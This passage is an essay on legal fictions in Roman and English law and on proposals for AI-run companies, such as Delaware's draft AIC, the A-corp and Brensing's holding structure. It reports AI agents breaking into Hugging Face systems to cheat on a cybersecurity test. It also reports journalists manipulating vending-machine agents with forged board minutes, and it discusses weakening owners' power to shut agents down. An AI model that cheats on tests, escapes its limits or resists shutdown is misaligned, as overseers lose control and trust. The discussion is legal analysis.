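| John Doe's lease | From about 1650 | Common Law Procedure Act 1852 | A writ in the claimant's own name | About 200 years |

The starting dates are rough because these practices spread gradually. Some historians think the three courts' powers over debts did not fully overlap until 1685, which would shorten the interval before the Act of 1832 to about 150 years.

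### Justinian's law on the empty title

In a few lines addressed to Julian, one of his chief ministers, Justinian ended the divided ownership that Gaius had described. He called the distinction between the two kinds of owner a ridiculous example of the old jurists' subtlety. He complained that the phrase "by the law of the Quirites" was a riddle that nobody met in practice and that only confused young men starting to study law. From then on, anyone who owned a slave or anything else was to be its full and lawful owner.

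Weber (2015), in *A Hypothesis regarding Justinian's decisiones and the Digest*, dates the law to 530 or 531. It is one of 33 laws that Weber confidently places among the "Fifty Decisions", with which Justinian settled questions the jurists had left in dispute. Most of the others mention the dispute, but this one gives only the complaint about students. The original may have said more, since editors revised the decisions for the second edition of Justinian's Code in 534, and Justinian forbade anyone to cite the earlier versions.

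The law made Aulus, who had bought the slave without the ceremony, the only owner. Titius lost his title without compensation, though it had long been worth very little. Probably few people were still in his position, since the ceremony had died out. His title had still mattered to a slave whom Aulus freed, because it made the slave a Latin instead of a citizen. Justinian removed that consequence at about the same time by granting citizenship to all slaves whose masters lawfully freed them, because he wanted more citizens.

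Justinian kept the Publician action because someone who had bought in good faith from a non-owner still needed it. His compilers preserved the fiction of completed possession but discarded the title that had first made the action useful to buyers like Aulus.

### One writ for three courts

In February 1828 Henry Brougham, a barrister and Whig MP, spoke for about six hours in the House of Commons on the faults of the English courts. The government then appointed two commissions, one on the common-law courts and the other on land law. The work of the first led to the Uniformity of Process Act 1832.

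Until then each court had its own ways of starting a lawsuit. The Act's preamble described their variety as inconvenient but did not mention that many of them depended on false statements. Parliament gave all three courts the same writ of summons for claims about debts, contracts and injuries. The writ ordered the defendant to appear within eight days and named the real kind of claim. With it, Edmund Larke, the Norwich draper, could have sued Robert Mason for his £60 in the King's Bench without accusing him of trespass, or in the Exchequer without pretending to owe the king money.

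Parliament ended the false statements by letting every court keep the cases it had taken, rather than by enforcing the old division of work, which would have sent Larke back to the Common Pleas. Defendants did not recover their lost defence, the oath with eleven neighbours, which creditors had been able to avoid since *Slade's Case* in 1602. Parliament abolished it in 1833. The three courts became divisions of a new High Court in 1875, and within six years the Queen's Bench Division had absorbed the other two.

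### What the Real Property Commissioners found

The commissioners on the law of land, most of them conveyancers, published their first report in 1829. They wrote that once people had created or transferred an interest in land, English law came "almost as near to perfection as can be expected in any human institutions". But they objected to the methods people had to use to create or transfer those interests, and they recommended replacing fines and recoveries with a deed.

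In April 1830 the Marquess of Lansdowne asked the Lord Chancellor whether he meant to bring in a bill on fines and recoveries that session. He said they involved "great delay and expense, and hazard" (Hansard, 2 April 1830). The delay and expense came from the court terms, the attorneys and the officers' fees. The hazard was that a mistake in the lawsuit might leave the entail in place, and a descendant could later claim the land from a buyer.

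In the *Fines and Recoveries Act 1833*, which the Irish Statute Book reprints as passed, Parliament forgave many mistakes people had made in using the old forms. Clerks had written parties' names wrongly or left land out of the description. Families had registered the preliminary deed too late, or had forgotten that someone else, such as a trustee, held the legal title and ought to have joined in. Some landowners had gone to courts with no jurisdiction over the land, and others to people with no authority to hold a court.

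Few people defended the recovery for its own sake. When the conveyancer James Humphreys proposed in 1826 to replace the land law with a code, Edward Sugden, a leading conveyancer, published a reply defending the existing system, but he was mainly attacking codification. The officers who collected fees on each recovery had a more direct reason to keep it. In 1766 Blackstone had suggested letting the holder of an entail end it by a registered deed, and added that the officers could collect fees on the registrations if their income mattered. Parliament took 67 years to adopt the proposal, though it appeared in the best-known law book in England.

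By then Brougham was Lord Chancellor. According to Hansard, he told the Lords on 30 April 1833 that the legal profession unanimously believed nobody had ever deserved more gratitude from the public than the commissioners.

### A deed in place of the lawsuit

The Act received royal assent on 28 August 1833. Nobody could begin a fine or recovery after 31 December, and from then on the holder of an entail could dispose of the land by deed, as if he owned it in fee simple.

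Suppose Edward Lisle's father holds an estate for life under a family settlement. Edward has an entail that takes effect when his father dies, and his uncle's family will take the land if Edward's line dies out. With his father's consent, Edward can sign a deed that ends the rights of his descendants and his uncle's family, if he registers it in the Court of Chancery within six months. Without that consent, his deed binds only his descendants and creates a base fee, which is all a fine would have given him. If his father is dead, Edward normally needs nobody's consent.

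The father is the *protector of the settlement*, an office that Parliament created in 1833. His veto began as a side effect of the old lawsuit, called a recovery, which a son could not stage without his father's help. Parliament abolished recoveries but kept the veto. For some older settlements, it defined the protector as the person who would have had to supply the defendant for a recovery.

The father could refuse consent for any reason. Judges could not treat him as a trustee, and any agreement he made to withhold consent was void. Parliament also exempted his dealings with his son from Chancery's rules on bargains over such powers, so he could still make his consent conditional on a new settlement, as fathers had done for generations.

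The creator of a settlement gained some influence, since he could name up to three protectors to act in the father's place. But he could not tell them how to use their discretion, so he could not create an unbreakable entail. Parliament left *De donis* in force, so entailed land still went to the holder's descendants if he did nothing, only promised to sell, or tried to leave the land by will. But he could now sign a disentailing deed on any day of the year, so they no longer stood to gain if he died while the courts were not sitting.

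Under the *Fines and Recoveries Act 1833*, Edward could disinherit his descendants because Parliament had given him the power to do so. The old reasoning would have given them a right to imaginary land from the court crier, but the Act did not. Section 15, which grants the power, is still in the official text of the Act, although nobody has been able to create a new entail since 1997.

### The few rights that Parliament gave back

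The Act did restore one old right. On some manors that had belonged to the Crown before the Norman Conquest, tenants of land known as *ancient demesne* took land disputes to the lord's own court. If a tenant used a fine or recovery at Westminster instead, the land became ordinary freehold and the lord lost his rents and services. To reverse the fine or recovery, the lord had to bring his own case.

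Under section 6, such land became part of the manor again on 1 January 1834, with the old rents and services, only if somebody had acknowledged the lord's rights over it in the previous twenty years. Otherwise the lord got nothing back, and after 1833 nobody could bring the case that reversed the old lawsuits.

Other exceptions protected people who had already benefited from a mistake. If a descendant had taken possession of land because a recovery was defective, the Act did not validate the recovery against him. It also did not revive recoveries that a court had already reversed. Separately, it kept the exemption for land the king had given in tail.

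Married women had used fines to convey their land, as Senche Babington did in 1538, because a wife could not do so by an ordinary deed. From 1834 she could use a deed, but she needed her husband's agreement, and a judge or other official had to question her in his absence to make sure she consented freely. The fine had involved a similar examination. Parliament removed the pretended lawsuit but kept the husband's control. Most wives could not dispose of their land alone until after the Married Women's Property Act 1882.

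### John Doe after 1833

In the old actions for freehold land, the claimant had sued in his own name. The Real Property Limitation Act 1833 barred people from starting most of these actions after the end of 1834. The main exceptions were a widow's claim to her share of her husband's land and disputes over the right to appoint a parish priest. Everyone else had to use ejectment.

For almost eighteen years after that, a freeholder who wanted his land back normally had to sue in the name of John Doe. Reformers who objected to the old procedure had first abolished the actions that used no fiction, and kept the fictitious one because it worked.

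The same Act usually gave an owner twenty years to recover land from someone who had taken possession of it. The old writ of right could allow him up to sixty. When the time ran out, he lost his title as well as his right to sue, so an owner who neither used the land nor received rent for it could not keep even a bare title indefinitely.

Parliament abolished the Doe fiction in the Common Law Procedure Act 1852. Alice Ward could now sue Peter Gill for the farm in her own name, by a writ addressed to the people in possession. She no longer needed a lease, and Gill no longer had to admit that anyone had thrown Doe out.

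The Act also required lawyers to leave out several other allegations that nobody had to prove. In an action of *trover*, an owner suing someone who was keeping his goods used to allege that he had lost them and that the defendant had found them. Creditors had alleged promises that their debtors never made, and people who sued for trespass had alleged force where there was none. Since none of this had needed proof, leaving it out did not change who won. But lawyers went on sorting claims into the old categories, and *Surviving Fictions* quotes Frederic Maitland's remark that the buried forms of action "still rule us from their graves".

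### Blackstone's defence and its limits

Writers often treat Blackstone as the defender of fictions and Jeremy Bentham as their enemy. Meacham reports in *Are legal fictions still useful* that Blackstone called them "highly beneficial and useful" when they prevented a mischief or removed an inconvenience, subject to the maxim that "no fiction shall extend to work an injury".

An English case decided in 1774 shows the maxim at its best. General John Mostyn, the British governor of Minorca, had imprisoned a local man named Anthony Fabrigas and banished him to Spain without trial. Fabrigas sued him in London, where a plaintiff had to say that the events had happened somewhere in England. He therefore claimed that Minorca was in the parish of St Mary-le-Bow in the City of London. Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, did not let Mostyn defeat the suit by pointing out that this was false, and Fabrigas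 kept the £3,000 that a jury had awarded him.

John Doe's lease passes Blackstone's test almost as easily, because Gill could still prove that the farm was his. The creditor's invented trespass does less well because it exposed Mason to arrest for something he had not done. The shift from debt to a broken promise also took away his right to clear himself by oath. The common recovery fails the test altogether, because the heirs' only compensation was the crier's imaginary land. Blackstone approved of what recoveries achieved because he disliked entails, but he made fun of the judges' reasoning and wanted a deed to replace the lawsuit.

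### Bentham on judges who made law by fiction

Bentham thought that legal fictions were meant for "stealing legislative power". Meacham quotes him as writing that "Unlicensed thieves use pick-lock keys; licensed thieves use fictions". The recovery supports his view better than any other form, because in 1285 Parliament had barred holders of entails from selling, and judges let them sell without an Act of Parliament.

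The legal historian S. F. C. Milsom replied that judges were usually passive, accepting fictions that came from "countless individual lawyers", each trying to get one client out of a difficulty. This is a fair description of the 1440s, when a few landowners a year arranged recoveries, but in Mary Portington's Case in 1613 the judges themselves refused to enforce a clause that a giver had written to prevent a recovery. In the King's Bench, judges and clerks also profited from the fees from the invented trespass.

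Recoveries are harder to call theft after the 1540s, when Parliament protected only the king's gifts from them and so seemed to accept the rest. But the people who lost most were descendants, many not yet born, who had no say in the lawsuits or the Acts.

Bentham also argued that a judge's fiction was a foolish lie if he could have reached the result without it and a wicked one if he could not, and *Surviving Fictions* quotes this with approval. By this test, the Roman praetor's fiction that let a buyer collect a bankrupt's debts was foolish, since Publius Rutilius did the same thing with a plain formula. The fiction English judges used to allow recoveries was wicked, because they had no power to repeal a statute.

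The jurist John Austin, who agreed with Bentham on much else, thought it ridiculous to suppose that fictions had deceived anyone. He suggested that a judge might use one to placate people who loved the old law, treating that law with respect while he "knocked [it] on the head". That would explain why the nobility, who valued entails, put up with a device that defeated entails, though it would not make the device any fairer to the heirs.

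According to Quinn (2013), in *Fuller on legal fictions*, Bentham traced the harm of fictions to their use in deceptive argument. He accepted talk of things that do not strictly exist if he could restate the sentence in terms of things that do. He believed any legal fiction could be translated this way, and his advice was to "burn the original" and use the translation. The Act of 1852 did nearly that when it replaced John Doe with the claimant.

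### Fuller's test of belief

Lon Fuller held that a fiction is dangerous only when people believe it. This explains why Doe and Roe did so little harm, since no judge or attorney thought they existed. It does not explain the harm done by the recovery. No one in court believed in Hugh Hunt or the crier's land either, yet White's heirs lost their inheritance. Buyers also risked losing land if a clerk wrote a name wrongly, however well they understood the procedure.

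Justinian's complaint was different. He objected that the Quiritary title confused students more than it deceived them. Someone who read *De donis* and trusted its words could certainly have been misled, but an English landowner had a lawyer to tell him what it meant in practice, so the fiction cost him the lawyer's bill.

### Maine's early stage of law

Maine's position lies between Blackstone's and Bentham's. He called fictions "invaluable expedients for overcoming the rigidity of law" at a particular stage of a society's progress, when people want improvement but dislike open change. He thought modern law had outgrown them and that they made it hard to arrange the law in a sensible order, a complaint close to Justinian's about the Quiritary title.

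The dates fit this account poorly. English fictions flourished when Parliament was already legislating freely. Henry VIII's parliaments rewrote the law of uses and wills while landowners were suffering hundreds of recoveries a year. In 1661 Parliament legislated on arrests, and the King's Bench responded by adding a clause to its writ. Roman emperors had also been making law for centuries before Justinian abolished the empty title. Legislators could have changed the old forms long before they did, but they had no reason to hurry because most influential people had already obtained what they wanted through the fiction.

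Lawyers also kept inventing fictions after Parliament abolished the old ones, although Bentham, who died in 1832, had thought it unlikely that anyone would create another. In *Collen v. Wright* (1857), a land agent named Wright had agreed to lease a farm to Collen on behalf of the owner, who had not authorised him to do so. Wright believed he had the authority, so Collen could not accuse him of fraud. The judges held that Wright had impliedly promised that he had authority, though he had in fact made no such promise, and his executors had to pay Collen. Frederick Pollock, another historian of the common law, called this one of the law's most brilliant fictions and cited it against Maine.

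Brian Tamanaha reviewed a collection of essays on the subject for Jotwell in 2015. He thinks there is a strong case that a formal legal system needs fictions to work properly, because general rules sometimes give bad results and a judge who openly sets one aside seems to be breaking the law, especially if the rule is in a statute. *Surviving Fictions* argues instead that fictions were at best scaffolding, which should be taken down once the house is finished.

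Parliament used fictions to abolish fictions. Where landowners had promised before 1834 to go through a fine or recovery, and the new deed could not achieve the same result, section 3 required them to sign a deed declaring what they wanted, which would take effect as if the lawsuit had actually happened. Section 5 required judges to treat courts that had never had lawful authority as if they had. These clauses are as untrue as anything said about Hugh Hunt, but they state openly which falsehood judges must accept and what follows from it.

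## Companies owned by people and managed by AI

Delaware's corporation statute puts a board of directors in charge of each company and requires every director to be a natural person, so software cannot serve on the board. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite the rule in *How to Count AIs* to contrast ordinary corporations with the AI-run kind they propose. The rule restricts only who can be a director, and a board may still approve whatever a program recommends.

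It also covers only corporations. The *limited liability company* (LLC) is a more flexible kind of American company whose owners, called members, decide by private contract who will run it. LLC statutes generally don't require managers to be human.

### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2016 that these statutes make possible a company with no people in it. In his scheme, one person forms an LLC as its only member, signs an operating agreement under which a particular program determines what the company does, and then withdraws. The company, now controlled only by the program, keeps its bank account and can still make contracts.

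The withdrawal is the weak point, because many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern answered that in some states this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, adds that the argument depends on the statutes not expressly requiring a human being. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, replied to Bayern that such companies would help people escape responsibility and hide crimes, and called on legislators to prevent them.

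According to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said that an AI agent (software that acts toward a goal without a person approving each step) probably could not start an LLC there because the state's rules include various "human touches". Her remark does not fully address the company Bayern describes, which a human founds and then leaves.

In every arrangement described so far, someone kept the old title. Bayern's company would have no owner, so nobody would have the legal power to dismiss the program.

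### What the Delaware draft requires

In 2025 Delaware's legislature passed a resolution that led the state's AI Commission to set up a Sandbox Subcommittee, whose task was to draft rules for a supervised trial of AI agents in corporate governance (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). The result is a draft bill dated 2 June 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026). It would create the *artificial intelligence company* (AIC) and a *regulatory sandbox*, a temporary programme in which approved applicants could form AICs.

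Suppose Priya Nolan wants an AI agent to run a business that resells spare machine parts to factories. An AIC has exactly one owner, called its member. The general definition allows the member to be a person, but only a Delaware entity can apply during the trial, so Nolan must first form an LLC or something similar. She must also name an individual to act for it. The public certificate gives the LLC's name and states that an AI agent manages the business, and the company's name must include a phrase such as "A.I.C." Anyone who looks up the company will see that an AI runs it, but they may not learn that Nolan is behind the LLC.

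Unlike a corporation, which must have human directors, an AIC must have an AI manager. If Nolan's agent stops working, her LLC has to run the business itself and designate a new agent within 30 days. A court can dissolve an AIC that has gone 30 days without an agent.

The drafters also closed the gap that Bayern found. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot change this. One AIC also cannot be the member of another. The draft does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an LLC that owns a second AIC, though the officials who run the trial could refuse to admit such an arrangement.

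| Decision | Ordinary Delaware corporation | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing who runs the company | Shareholders elect the directors | The member designates the AI agent |
| Daily business and contracts | Officers, under the directors | The AI agent |
| Paying out profits | The directors | The AI agent or the member |
| Suing in the company's name | Usually the directors | Only the member |
| Dismissing whoever runs the company | Shareholders can vote directors out | No express rule |
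| Closing the company | The directors and then the shareholders | The member, unless the operating agreement provides otherwise |

Under section 81-702 of the bill, only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights, so Nolan's LLC would decide whether to take a customer to court. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe the bill differently in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, writing that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction".

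### Whether the owner can dismiss the agent

Some clauses imply that the member can dismiss the manager, but none expressly grants that power. The manager is by definition the agent that the member "has designated". The member may change the agent's structure, abilities and training, and may read every company record, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do. The agent must document each action in a signed record.

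Applicants must also swear that they have "the technical and operational ability to terminate" the agent. They owe this duty to the state, and it applies when the trial ends or officials suspend it. It does not give Nolan's LLC a right to switch the agent off at will, though an owner who can do so at the state's request can presumably do so at other times.

The owner could sign away the power to replace the agent or dissolve the company. The operating agreement governs the member's rights, except for a list of matters that it may not alter. The list includes dissolution by a court and dissolution for lack of a member, but not dissolution by the member's own decision or replacement of a working agent. A lender who trusted the software more than he trusted Nolan could therefore ask her LLC to promise to keep the agent and never close the company. Delaware's drafters could prevent this by adding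 both powers to the list, much as English judges refused to enforce clauses against recoveries.

During the trial, the state has the clearest power to take back control. The Secretary of State, or someone she appoints, can suspend a participant at once and order its AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds, such as harm to the state's residents. The participant can appeal to the committee that oversees the trial, but not under the statute that normally lets people challenge agencies in court.

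### What the agent is presumed to know

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended. Courts usually look for a company's knowledge in its staff, and an AIC may have no staff. Under the draft, the agent and the AIC are presumed to know any fact the agent has or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". The agent is also presumed to have intended its acts and the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

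Suppose Nolan's agent sells a factory some bearings that their maker has recalled. It is enough for the factory that the notice was in the agent's data or that the agent could have worked out the recall from its training, even if no employee had heard of it. For a model trained on much of the public internet, that could cover nearly anything published before its training ended.

It is unclear whether the company could rebut this. The clause uses the word "presumed", but under an earlier clause in the same section the agent is "deemed" to have the same knowledge. Depending on which word a judge follows, the rule is either an ordinary presumption, which the company could disprove, or a legal fiction in the strict sense.

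Under either reading, the presumption covers the agent and the company but not the owner. It therefore helps the factory win against the AIC but does little to show what Nolan's LLC knew.

### Who pays when the agent causes harm

As under ordinary limited liability, the member does not owe the AIC's debts merely because it owns the company. The draft also rules out holding the member responsible on the ground that the company was the member's "instrumentality" or agent. The trial judge used the agency argument against Aron Salomon.

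Both arguments become available again if the AIC was not "adequately capitalized" when the harm occurred. To meet that test, it must be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, and it must have enough capital for its work. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or near-cash assets. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft contains no figure.

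Even if the company has enough capital, the member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. "Wilful" includes conduct that the member should have known was illegal, so it is easier to prove than the word suggests. The member is also liable if it let the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Ordinary law still applies to the owner's own conduct, so a factory might sue Nolan's LLC for carelessly setting up the agent.

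Two other clauses could undo much of the protection. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and Nolan's AIC has $150,000 in cash and no debts. The agent then sends the wrong parts, a production line stops, and the AIC owes $2 million. It needs about $1.95 million more to be adequately capitalised. Under section 81-402, the member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce this duty. Read literally, these clauses let the factory make the LLC pay almost the whole loss. But section 81-303 frees the member from the company's debts even "by way of contribution", so a judge would have to decide which clause prevails.

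Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection. The conflict between these clauses is one reason to share her doubt. Nolan herself is safer than her LLC because the LLC has limited liability of its own. The LLC must prove that it has enough capital when it applies, but the draft does not expressly require it to keep that capital afterwards.

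### The arguments over the bill

Nay, who wrote the article with Patibanda-Sanchez, runs Norm Ai, a legal technology company that leads a partnership with the state to develop the rules. The two argue that banning AI-run companies would fail because the technology already exists and the businesses would move abroad or onto anonymous networks. They say giving an agent "a recognizable legal identity" would instead create a known defendant with money set aside for claims. They add that the modern corporation was also controversial at first.

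They can also point to the trial's limits. An AIC may deal only with other entities, not with individual consumers, and must first tell them that Delaware does not endorse it, when the test will end and where to complain. A participant may ask to be excused from particular state rules, but the agency that administers a rule can refuse, and nobody can be excused from criminal or consumer-protection law. Each test lasts up to 24 months and the whole programme 30. The Act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless legislators extend it.

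According to Spotlight Delaware, Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Sandbox Subcommittee, said that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to trading platforms and that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong. The second claim is doubtful for most businesses. If Nolan's ordinary LLC used an agent to sell parts, the LLC would owe the money for the agent's mistakes. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, University of Pennsylvania law professor David Hoffman said the idea "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability".

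The bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to join, and compared it to the one any LLC provides. There is little reason to form an AIC if its shield is no stronger than an LLC's, and if it is stronger, the critics are right to ask why AI agents should have it. The other likely benefit is certainty. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thought the state might be seeking certainty but would most likely end up with "an overly generous liability shield". Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, expects the shield to "encourage riskier models to be used", according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. How much it does so depends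 largely on the minimum capital, since an owner who can lose only a small sum has less reason to be careful.

Christopher Bruner, who teaches business law at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm AI-run companies might cause, and that nobody knew which companies the state would admit. The draft leaves admission to a committee of ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the state's chief justice. The Secretary of State chairs it and appoints two of the others. Banking is the only lawful business the draft excludes. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" but that he did not think a company would do that.

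The state also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks the state would be irresponsible to ignore the subject, because so many businesses already register there.

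In July, while the draft was circulating, AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. State senator Stephanie Hansen said such incidents gave her "a lot of pause". Callahan replied that the agents had escaped from technical sandboxes (sealed computing environments), whereas Delaware's is a legal one, and that the difference was "like a firewall and a fire code". The distinction is fair, but the draft also relies on the owner being able to stop the agent. Norm Ai executives concede in a background paper obtained by WHYY that agents' behaviour "may not be fully predictable" in every situation.

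On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* quotes Comer's concern that the plan could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors" from responsibility for reckless acts. He also feared that established companies might use the rules to shut out competitors. He asked for documents since January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", by 9 November. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), he warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do about AI. Meyer noted that the letter came just before an election. Burns, a Democrat like Meyer, said that concern about AI was not partisan.

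Krista Griffith, a Democratic state representative on the subcommittee, defended the draft as a controlled trial. She told Delaware Public Media that an attorney would review the agents' logs, but the June draft doesn't provide for this. Officials may inspect the records but the public may not. The journalist Holly Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* on 19 November that nobody had introduced the bill. At the end of October the AI Commission still had questions about it. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

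### The A-corp and its digital certificate

The Delaware draft refers to "the AI agent" as though anyone could identify it. Arbel and colleagues doubt this and imagine a case in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult programs from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and no developer accepts that its program gave the instruction to do so.

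Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI systems. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's action to a responsible human, while "thick" identity tells AI actors apart so that a court can penalise the one that misbehaved. They think the law will need both because people will not watch AI agents closely enough for human liability to deter every harm.

One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AI systems. The human owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate, which it can use to sign contracts, borrow money or sell the company's property. The manager can also grant narrower permissions to other programs, such as ordering stock up to a certain price. Only actions taken with the certificate legally count as the company's, and they can be traced to the owner, who may be responsible for harm he could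 reasonably have prevented.

The certificate settles thin identity fairly simply. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. An AI system needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and it would hold them through the A-corp. A manager that gave the certificate to a program with different goals might lose everything, so it would check its subordinates carefully. Companies whose managers checked badly would run out of money and close. The survivors would each pursue consistent goals and would obey the law to avoid paying damages, even if no manager cared about lawfulness.

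This is somewhat plausible as a prediction, because human companies respond to fines similarly. But bad managers may do a lot of harm before they go bankrupt, and a manager with one short-term aim may not mind losing the company afterwards. Arbel and colleagues also expect the companies' goals to "generally match those of high-level agentic managers". The owner's wishes would then count only as far as the AI manager shares them, much as the Pennsylvania Railroad's managers in effect chose their own supervisors. Arbel and colleagues also respond to the objection that such companies would gradually disempower people.

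### A human-controlled company above an AI-run one

Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, proposes a structure with two companies. A holding company, controlled by a human with fiduciary duties, owns an operating company and is its director. An AI system runs the operating company's daily business, including making contracts and holding property. The holding company can veto the AI system's decisions or shut it down.

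The design works only in a country where one company can be a director of another. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, so Brensing chose Cyprus and Malta. He says a pilot in Cyprus is under development.

The owner's powers are clearer here than in the Delaware draft. Certain events, such as a breach of criminal law, automatically suspend the AI system's autonomy, and the holding company takes direct control. The operating company must also publish quarterly reports and have an outside audit every year.

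The owner receives no profit, however. The operating company keeps half of its net profits, and the other half pays for research, legal work and political advocacy, including for the possible legal recognition of AI systems. Brensing's owner would have control without profits, the reverse of most shareholders' position. She might intervene more readily than an owner who feared losing income, but she would also have less reason to pay attention.

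Brensing does not want her to intervene freely. He lists an "arbitrary" shutdown among the risks of human misuse and expects publicity and legal exposure to discourage it. He describes his aim as cooperation between people and AI systems rather than human control over them. She therefore has a legal veto that the design discourages her from using, much as convention discourages the British monarch from refusing a bill.

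His claim that a human remains ultimately liable is also too strong. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that legal personhood for AI systems would mainly shield the companies behind them. Brensing accepts that this criticism applies to badly designed schemes, but says courts can pierce the corporate veil if someone uses his structure to avoid legal duties. But the holding company is a separate legal person too. Cyprus's company law derives largely from England's, where judges keep that exception narrow, so a customer with an unpaid claim might get nothing from the person in charge.

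### Shops run by AI agents

The known trials have been small. In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic, working with Andon Labs, let an earlier version of its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to under $800. Later that year newer models did better, and the shop mostly stopped losing money.

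Quinn describes a larger experiment, Andon Market, a store that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices, hires the employees and posts monthly updates on the store's blog.

The trial most relevant to ownership took place in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported on it in December 2025. Another version of the Claude shop ran a vending machine there, and a second AI agent supervised it as chief executive. Reporters persuaded the shop agent to give its goods away. When the supervising agent tried to stop this, a reporter produced forged board minutes stating that the board had suspended the chief executive's authority and all for-profit sales. The agents accepted the minutes, and the business ended more than $1,000 in debt.

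The agents had no reliable way to tell who was entitled to give them orders. Under the Delaware draft, the member must put its actions in a signed record, but a forger can copy a signature, and the draft has no rule on how the agent should check that a signature is real. The A-corp's certificate would show that an order to a supplier came from the company. An owner would need something similar to show the agent that an instruction to stop came from her.

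## Human officeholders whose decisions come from AI systems

Delaware requires company directors to be human, but its rule does not settle who actually makes their decisions. For ministers, lenders, inventors and doctors too, the law requires a human to hold the office or sign the paper but usually leaves open how that person reaches a decision. The signature may still matter to someone harmed by the decision, because it can show whom to sue or ask for a review.

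### Albania's virtual minister

On 12 September 2025 President Bajram Begaj of Albania reappointed Edi Rama as prime minister by decree. Article 2 also made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'", according to the translation in Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. Albanian reports of the decree use "virtual minister" instead of "ministry". Diella was a chatbot, shown as a woman in folk costume, that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. On 11 September Rama had announced that it would become a minister responsible for public procurement. He promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible".

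Diella was not among the sixteen ministers Begaj appointed three days later. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The Albanian Government's list of the new cabinet mentions Diella only in Rama's entry. British ministers exercise powers that formally belong to the monarch, whereas in Albania the program got a new title and Rama and other officials kept the powers.

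Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the clause. They argued that the president had invented a ministerial post and given the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor any statute. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The court could not review the clause in the abstract because the clause gave a task to one particular person and laid down no general rule. The members of parliament could not bring a dispute between state bodies because they had not shown that anyone had interfered with their powers. They also argued that Diella did not qualify as a minister, and the judges answered that nobody had appointed Diella to the cabinet.

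*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the central passage of the Constitutional Court's ruling. The judges described Diella, the virtual minister, as a program that represents no real person with legal capacity, so the rules on who may hold office do not apply to it. They also found that it was not a ministry, since it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. The court shared the opposition's view of what Diella was, which is partly why the opposition's challenge failed.

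Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided whether the clause was constitutional, since a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. They also thought presenting a program as a minister was more than a matter of image. The objection has some force, because the government can keep calling Diella a minister, and people who do not read court decisions may believe it.

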